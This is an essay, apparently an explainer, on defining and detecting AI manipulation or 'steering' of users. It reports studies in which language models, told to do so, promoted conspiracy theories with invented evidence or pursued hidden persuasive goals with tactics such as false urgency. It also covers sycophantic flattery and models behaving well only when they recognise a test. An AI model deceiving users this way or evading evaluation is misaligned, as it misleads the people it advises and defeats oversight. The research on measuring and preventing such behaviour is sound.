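Tarsney judges influence by its results rather than by method or attitude. The standard is what a person would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", after being given all the relevant information available to humanity and enough time to think. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the person's beliefs further from those they would endorse under these conditions. It is manipulative if it tends to move their choice further from the one they would endorse.

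The conditions are only semi-ideal because the person doesn't have to reason well or reach the right conclusion. Tarsney wants to avoid a standard based on truth or rationality, since developers or regulators would then decide what is true or rational for everyone else. A system held to such a standard might conceal a vaccine's side effects to produce the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

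Tarsney writes "endorse" because what an informed person would choose for themselves isn't always what a less informed person should do. Someone who has read everything doesn't need to look for more information, but can see that their less informed self should.

To see how the standard works, suppose two people would both give a policy a 60% chance of success if they had read everything available. One now gives it 40% and the other 55%. Both then hear the same true argument, which raises each estimate by 25 points.

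| Before | After | Distance from 60% before | Distance from 60% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 20 points | 5 points |
| 55% | 80% | 5 points | 20 points |

One listener learns from the argument and the other is misled by it, so an honest speaker who doesn't know what listeners already believe could deceive some of them without being at fault. Tarsney accepts this because the aim is to protect people from being misled, not to assign blame.

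It is harder to accept that a trick is unobjectionable if it leads someone to the right choice. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) argues that the process of deception is always harmful because it bypasses people's rational decision-making. Tarsney's definition can partly answer this objection because it applies to one question at a time. If a model invents a study that persuades someone to quit smoking, a choice they would endorse if fully informed, then under this definition it hasn't manipulated that choice, but it has deceived them about whether the study exists.

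Tarsney's account doesn't cover tricks that contain no falsehood. If the friend shames the woman into staying away from her abusive partner without telling her anything untrue, and she would endorse staying away, the account doesn't count this as manipulation. Many people would still feel that she had a right to object.

### Where the accounts disagree

The table shows when each of the four cases counts as steering.

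| | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Carelessness | Informed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card advice with arithmetic | No | No, if the user follows the arithmetic | No | No, if the developer cared about showing reasons | No |
| Slanted autocomplete | Yes | Not literally | Yes, unless the company thinks the other side deserves no attention | If the company didn't care whether the sentences gave good reasons | If it moves writers away from their informed view |
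| Praise for the restaurant plan | If the user doesn't know that the assistant praises most plans | Not literally | If someone meant to mislead | If the developer aimed only to please | If it changes the decision or raises false hopes |
| Unmentioned retirement age | If hiding can be accidental | Yes | No, because nobody is trying to mislead | No, because nobody is aiming for 65 | For users who would prefer another age |

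The autocomplete tool counts as steering unconditionally only under the hidden-influence account, though most people would probably call it the clearest case. Under Tarsney's definition, the tool isn't steering at all if its users would have reached the company's view anyway after reading everything.

People disagree about the restaurant case for a different reason. Suppose the user gives the plan a 60% chance of success, would give it 30% if fully informed, and gives it 75% after the assistant's praise. The praise is then deceptive on Tarsney's definition. But if the user would have resigned anyway, the praise didn't change their choice, so it wasn't manipulative. The assistant's silence about the risks didn't change the user's estimate either.

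That doesn't make the silence acceptable. A friend who keeps quiet while someone makes a terrible decision hasn't manipulated them, but has let them down. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, and that these terms vary. Someone who asks for an honest opinion is owed more than a passer-by. So flattery may be wrong partly because it fails to do an adviser's job, which is different from steering. An assistant's friendly manner is hard to condemn in itself, because the same social cues that make the assistant easy to use can also deceive, as *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) observes.

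Some philosophers have given up on a single definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features that an influence can have to different degrees, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is better to identify the feature that prompted a complaint and ask whether it is a problem.

Barnhill's approach works well here, and it doesn't require us to decide which cases count as "manipulation". Users of the autocomplete tool can complain that the company concealed its slant and left out the other side. The restaurant owner can complain that the praise didn't depend on the plan. Someone who received the credit card advice can check the arithmetic and has no similar complaint.

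### When nobody chose the slant

The autocomplete company chose the slant of its suggestions. Suppose instead that the slant came from the training text or from the preferences of the people who rated the model's replies, and that nobody at the company knew about it. The suggestions and their effect on users would be the same.

One could argue that nobody is steering, because steering requires an intention, as deception does under traditional definitions. But then two groups of users could read the same sentences and change their minds in the same way, and only one group would have been steered, because only its text had an intention behind it. Neither group could tell which it was.

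The model may also be steering the user. Philosophers disagree about whether models have intentions, but some say technology can manipulate people in a looser sense that doesn't require them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that bring more purchases or votes. It could easily end up with tactics that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Flattery is less clear-cut than a deliberate lie. *AI Deception* (2023) lists it as a form of deception but calls such cases more complex than strategic deception, partly because only some of them are best explained by the system representing what the user believes.

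The developer is often a better candidate for the role of manipulator than the model is. People can manipulate without fully intending to. Kate Manne gives the example of a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want a certain result and be reckless about how one gets it. By this reasoning, if a developer wants users to keep coming back and takes no care over how the model achieves that, the developer is responsible for the flattery that results.

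A developer's responsibility for a slant depends on what it knew or could have found out. A slant is an accident if no reasonable test would have revealed it, but it becomes a choice once the developer has measured it and leaves it in place because users like it. Developers now have ample evidence that training on users' ratings can reward flattery, so they can hardly claim not to know about that. But a model has too many smaller leanings for any company to find them all, and removing one means choosing a replacement. A developer that discovers the assumption about retiring at 65 might reasonably keep it if the assistant starts mentioning it.

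Tarsney argues that a system that persuades people to buy a harmful product is dangerous regardless of what is going on inside it. This seems right about the danger, and it suggests treating blame separately. Intentions help determine who should be held responsible for an influence and how severely, but they matter much less to a user deciding whether to trust the next suggestion. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, considers it unresolved how to evaluate cases where a model misleads people and no identifiable human intention explains it.

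### Is there a neutral way to give advice?

Every reply puts something first and leaves most things out. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation after hearing the first. A surgeon who gives both figures still has to start with one. If there is no neutral way to present a choice, it may seem unfair to accuse someone of steering just for picking one way over another.

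In a survey, Noggle answers with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door, making the rival late for the interview, still does something wrong. Similarly, people can't escape accidental influences, but that doesn't excuse someone who exploits them on purpose. This is a good answer to the autocomplete company, but it is less useful to users of the savings assistant because nobody exploited the assumption about retirement.

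Influence can be more or less open to scrutiny, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers can measure how much framing matters without knowing which framing is neutral. Suppose 70 out of 100 patients agree to an operation when the surgeon tells them the survival rate, and 50 out of 100 similar patients agree when told the death rate. Then at least a fifth of patients would decide differently depending on the wording. If the surgeon gives both figures and the order changes the agreement rate by only 5 percentage points, the advice still isn't neutral, but far less depends on how the surgeon phrases it. Researchers could run the same comparison on a language model's advice by reversing the order of its arguments.

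Openness has to give people something they can use. The warnings about slanted autocomplete didn't work, perhaps because writers learned that something was missing but weren't given it. Similarly, a general notice that all financial advice rests on assumptions would do little for someone with a savings plan. Stating the assumption and showing what changes without it would be more useful. For example, if a plan assumes retirement at 65, a 35-year-old who wants £300,000 has to save £833 a month, ignoring interest. Retiring at 60 would take £1,000 a month. Someone who sees both figures can choose between them.

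The objection is also a problem for Tarsney's standard. Somebody has to present "all available information" in some order, and a person might reach different conclusions depending on whether they read the case for a policy or the case against it first. In that case, the standard yields a range of informed views instead of a single one. It can still identify advice that takes people well outside the range, but not advice that moves them within it.

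Complete openness is impossible. A reply that disclosed every omission would be too long to read, and an assistant that mentions only some omissions is still selecting what people see. So people can scrutinize a reply only to a degree, and how much scrutiny they are entitled to probably depends on the stakes. For example, an assistant suggesting a recipe doesn't need to list the dishes it rejected, but a plan for someone's life savings should at least state its main assumptions.

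### Fair to each person, troubling for everyone

All of these accounts describe influence on one person at a time. Suppose that before a referendum, millions of voters ask the same model about the proposal. The arguments on both sides are equally good, and the model presents both sides honestly, but it always starts with the same argument for voting yes. This order raises each voter's chance of voting yes by 2 percentage points. Few of them would have much reason to complain, since any adviser has to put some argument first.

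With 10 million voters, this adds 200,000 votes for yes. Now suppose that the same people had consulted 10,000 independent human advisers, with 1,000 clients each. Every adviser also influences clients by 2 points, but is equally likely to favour either side. Each adviser then shifts 20 votes, and most of these shifts cancel out. The net effect would typically be around

20 × √10,000 = 2,000 votes

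The model influences each voter no more than a human adviser would, but its effect on the result is a hundred times larger.

Tarsney gives a related reason for holding AI to stricter standards than people. Societies tolerate mild deception, such as an advertisement that mentions only a car's good points, partly because people have learned to expect it and are roughly equal in their ability to persuade one another. AI could affect collective behaviour far more because of its scale, even without literal falsehoods, and competing persuaders might not balance one another out. Akbulut and colleagues similarly warn that small harms to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

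But in the referendum there may be no individual harm to add up, because every voter heard good arguments from both sides. The complaint is about power, because a company's choice or an accident of training could decide a close vote, and voters have no say in either. People raise the same complaint about an owner who controls most of a country's newspapers, even if every article is accurate. The objection is serious, but it concerns who holds influence more than how the influence works, so calling the influence steering would be misleading.

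The objection to millions of people hearing the same argument is strongest on questions where well-informed people would still disagree. When a question has a settled answer, such as whether smoking causes cancer, it is hard to see what is wrong with them all hearing the same correct argument.

Sometimes individuals do have a complaint, because advice that is good for one person can be bad when everyone receives it. If a navigation app sends every driver down the same quiet street, it becomes congested. Drivers might not endorse following the directions if they knew that everyone else had received the same ones. By Tarsney's standard, the directions would then be misleading if that information was publicly available, and the app could correct this by telling drivers that everyone was sent the same way.

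Telling voters that everyone heard the same argument first wouldn't help in the same way, because it gives none of them a reason to vote differently. Randomizing which side the model presents first to each user would work better. The model's net effect on the referendum would then typically fall from 200,000 votes to fewer than a hundred, although each reply would influence its reader as much as before.

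## How can steering be detected and ruled out in practice?

Users are poor judges of whether a language model has steered them, so asking them is not a reliable way to detect it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans each talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. In the first of their four studies, the model was free to lie, and people rated its arguments for conspiracies as stronger than its arguments against them (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5). They rated the model as about equally unbiased whichever side it argued.

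People can know that a model is often wrong without knowing why. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, some participants learned that the model advising them had been wrong in four conversations in a row. They rated accidental error and deliberate misleading as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had told the model to mislead them. Testers therefore need checks that don't depend on what users notice.

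### Does the model push equally hard for false claims?

Honest evidence is easier to find for true claims than for false ones, so a model that persuades people through honest evidence should influence them less when it argues for a false claim. Testers can randomly assign which side the model argues for and compare how far people's views shift.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Users move 30 points out of 100 towards a claim when the model argues for a true one, and 28 points when it argues for a false one. On average they move 29 points towards whatever the model says, and the truth of the claim adds or subtracts only 1 point. If the model argues for the truth a share a of the time, the average movement towards the truth is

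30 × a − 28 × (1 − a)

The table compares this model with one whose users move only 5 points towards false claims.

| Invented example | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points for true claims, 28 for false | 1 point towards the truth | 24.2 points |
| 30 points for true claims, 5 for false | 12.5 points | 26.5 points |

Good average results can't show that a model's influence tracks the truth, because when the model is usually right, its users do almost equally well whether or not its influence tracks the truth. The difference matters when the model is often wrong, or when someone instructs it to mislead.

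With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point gap runs from about −3 to 7, so the test rules out a large advantage for the truth but not a modest one. If users began at 60 for the true claims and 40 for the false ones, they moved 30 of a possible 40 points on the true claims and 28 of a possible 60 on the false ones. The arguments for the false claims would then be less persuasive than the 2-point gap suggests.

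Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning which side the model argued on theories that people had chosen themselves. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories as false. The table shows how many points people's beliefs moved toward the side the model argued.

| Model | Arguing for the conspiracy | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
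| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, these models substantially shifted people's beliefs in both directions, except for GPT-5.2. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. So a model can pass this check by refusing to argue for falsehoods, even if its users would have believed them.

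Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that on questions with known answers, models changed people's minds slightly more often when arguing for the right answer (81% of the time) than for the wrong one (71%). The estimated gap was only about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, but 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. People seem to resist false arguments mainly on subjects they already know something about.

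A model can also pass an accuracy check while misleading people with true statements. Costello and colleagues found that even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted conspiracies, belief rose by about 11 points in each of the first two studies and 5 points in the third, where the model had to be accurate. The check also doesn't work for questions without a settled answer, such as whether the death penalty is ever justified.

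### Does it treat mirrored questions alike?

On contested questions, testers can make the same request from opposite sides. They might ask for one essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and another against it, then compare the evidence, caveats and effort in each. Anthropic calls this method Paired Prompts and has automated it to cover thousands of prompts. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the evaluation also measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

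Even scoring the replies is difficult. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 to re-grade 250 prompts that Claude had graded. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, so that user would have received much less help than the other.

A sycophantic model can pass this check by agreeing with both sides. Equal treatment can also be a fault. A model that argued equally well for and against a link between vaccines and autism would mislead half its readers. Testers can also only check for differences they think of. If they vary users' politics but not their planned retirement age, they won't discover that a savings assistant assumes everyone retires at 65.

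Testers who find no slant can still estimate an upper limit on how common it is. If they draw 300 pairs of questions at random and find no slant in any, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such pairs would show one. This limit applies only to the kind of question they sampled and the slants their graders can recognise. For example, OpenAI left web search out of the test described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, so the result can't show whether ChatGPT favours one side when it chooses sources.

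### Does the effect survive telling the user?

If people stop moving towards a model's view once they learn about its slant, the influence probably depended on their not knowing. If they still move, they may have good reason to, or they may be unable to correct for the slant, so a lasting effect doesn't rule out steering. For example, someone who learns that a credit card company built their assistant can still check its arithmetic and sensibly follow its advice. But warnings failed to protect users of slanted autocomplete, who had no obvious way to correct for what they had read.

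If the effect disappears when people are warned, that is not conclusive either, because the warning may make them distrust good advice. Testers should also give the same warning about an honest assistant. If people reject its advice just as often, the warning has only made them more suspicious.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulative tactics during a conversation. In the study, 488 US adults asked for advice from a model secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful aim, such as taking large financial risks. About half of them used DISARM. After the model's third reply, a notice warned these users that the chatbot could be manipulative, and labels then marked the replies that contained a manipulative tactic. Users could click on a reply to see the phrase in question, the tactic's name, how it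 might affect them and which hidden aim it might serve.

People without the interface moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the model's aim, compared with 3.3 points for people with it, a reduction of 78%. The interface worked much better than the autocomplete warnings, perhaps because DISARM pointed to particular phrases and explained what was wrong with them. But the tasks also differed, and Smith and colleagues didn't test the notice, labels and explanations separately. People with the interface disputed the model's claims in 28% of their messages and tried to redirect it in 24%, but they questioned its motives in under 5%. In about 40%, they carried on with the conversation.

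The experiment had no honest assistant for comparison, so general suspicion could explain part of the reduction. A bigger obstacle to using DISARM in practice is that its labels came from the model's own plan, in which the model recorded its tactic and aim before writing each reply. Users of a commercial chatbot cannot see such a plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, their classifier hardly agreed with the human judges, and the two judges agreed only moderately with each other.

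Corrections after a conversation can work too. Costello and colleagues told people that the model had misled them, then used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first study, belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This shows that the effect was reversible, but not that disclosure alone reversed it, because the second conversation also contained persuasive arguments.

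### Can the user state both sides?

Someone who has weighed the reasons for a conclusion should be able to give those reasons and the best case against it. Testers could ask people for both before and after a conversation with a model. Judges who hold the opposing view could then score the answers without knowing who had used the model. The testers would also need a comparison group that read a balanced text instead, since many people can't state the opposing case even before the conversation.

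This check would catch a model that leaves its users more certain but no better informed. However, people could pass it after being misled, or fail it without having been steered. In one of Costello and colleagues' conversations, GPT-4o used fabricated evidence to raise a participant's belief in a government chemtrail plot from 49% to 99%. That participant could probably have repeated the evidence, so judges have to check whether the reasons are true. People may also give reasons that played no part in changing their minds. A patient who sensibly trusts a doctor may fail the check because they can't explain the treatment or the alternatives. Failure is more worrying when people should be forming their own judgment, for example before a vote.

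Here is what the four checks would probably show in the four cases from the last section.

| | False claims | Mirrored questions | Telling the user | Stating both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card advice with arithmetic | Passes if the assistant won't argue for the worse option | No reason to expect equal treatment | Effect survives because the advice is sound | Passes if the user followed the arithmetic |
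| Slanted autocomplete | May pass, since its sentences are true | Fails | Effect survives although users have reason to object | Probably fails |
| Praise for the restaurant plan | Fails if it praises good and bad plans equally | Passes if it also praises people who keep their jobs | Effect probably shrinks | Fails if the user can't name the risks |
| Unmentioned retirement age | Tests nothing relevant | Passes unless testers vary the age | Effect shrinks for people who want another age | Fails if the user doesn't know about the assumption |

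Only the last check is likely to flag all three doubtful cases, but it is also the most likely to wrongly flag good advice that somebody took on trust.

### Separating tactics from effects

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured the process of manipulation separately from its outcome. They argue that a manipulative tactic wrongs people even if it fails, because it tries to undermine their reasoning. Their nine studies included 3,749 people in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India.

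Participants gave their view of a policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented health supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. It was told to use manipulative tactics with half of them. With the other half, it was given no such instruction and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

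To measure the process, the researchers had another model look for eight tactics in the policy conversations:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false promises
- false urgency
- pressure to conform
- maligning other groups
- making users doubt the people and institutions around them
- making users doubt their own perception

The outcomes measured were changes in people's views and whether people then acted on them, for example by signing a petition or committing part of their bonus payment. These percentages come from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially leaned the other way.

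| | Cards | Gemini, hidden goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: invested money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether people changed their views. In conversations about policy, the share of replies with at least one such tactic rose from 8.8% to 30.3% when the model was instructed to manipulate, but the share of people who changed sides hardly rose. In conversations about health, the same instructions made a clear difference. People changed their views less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned other groups or made them doubt the people around them. These are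 correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

Results from one setting were a poor guide to others. Gemini had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it less engaging on health. The cards in the health study were also unusually persuasive. People in India responded differently from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so testing a model only on Americans can't rule out steering elsewhere.

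The study shows why testers need both measures, but it is weaker as an estimate of how often ordinary assistants manipulate people. Gemini had a hidden goal of steering people in both groups, including the one where the rate was 8.8%. In simulated conversations where it was told only to help someone decide, the rate was 1.9%. The eight tactics also leave out flattery and selective emphasis, so both the restaurant assistant and the slanted autocomplete could score zero. The model used to detect the tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a harder set.

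### What the rules forbid

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

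The European Commission's guidelines on these bans, also from February 2025, are not legally binding. They exclude lawful persuasion from the bans and explain that a system can break the rules even if nobody intended it to manipulate people.

The harm condition excludes much of what people might call steering. A company that secretly slanted its autocomplete on the death penalty would be using a deceptive technique, but it would be hard to show that changing people's opinions had caused anyone significant harm. The restaurant owner's lost savings might well be significant harm, but a court would also have to decide whether routine flattery was a purposefully manipulative technique and whether it changed the owner's decision.

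Developers' own rules cover more, though they are not laws. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and emphasising some viewpoints over others. OpenAI also instructs its models not to be sycophantic.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic also wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, partly because a model that talks with so many people could have an outsized effect on society. By the constitution's test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing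 how it is influencing someone.

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure a model follows it. When Costello and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it complied in 97% of conversations, and about 41% of its checkable claims were false. GPT-5.2 complied in 21%. Ordinary users rarely give such instructions, but a business that builds a product on a model could give them.

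### What outsiders can test

Anyone with access to a model can test the requirements that concern its replies. They can send it good and bad business plans to see whether its praise depends on the plan's quality, or ask mirrored questions to see whether it leaves out one side's best evidence. They can also tell it to deceive people and see whether it refuses.

Requirements that concern people are harder to test. To find out whether Claude encourages independent thinking, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with people who don't use it. The harm condition in the AI Act is harder still to test because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm. They can measure small changes in belief or spending, but a regulator would need evidence of what real users lost and what they would otherwise have decided.

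Outsiders can find a slant in a model, but they usually can't tell whether the developer chose it, knew about it and kept it, or never noticed. To find out, they would need internal test results, training records and the hidden instructions that businesses give the model.

Tests of replies may also miss steering because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Better questions can't fully remove this weakness, but testers can make tests harder to recognise by copying the wording and length of real conversations. They can also compare the results with transcripts that users choose to share, although those users may not be typical.
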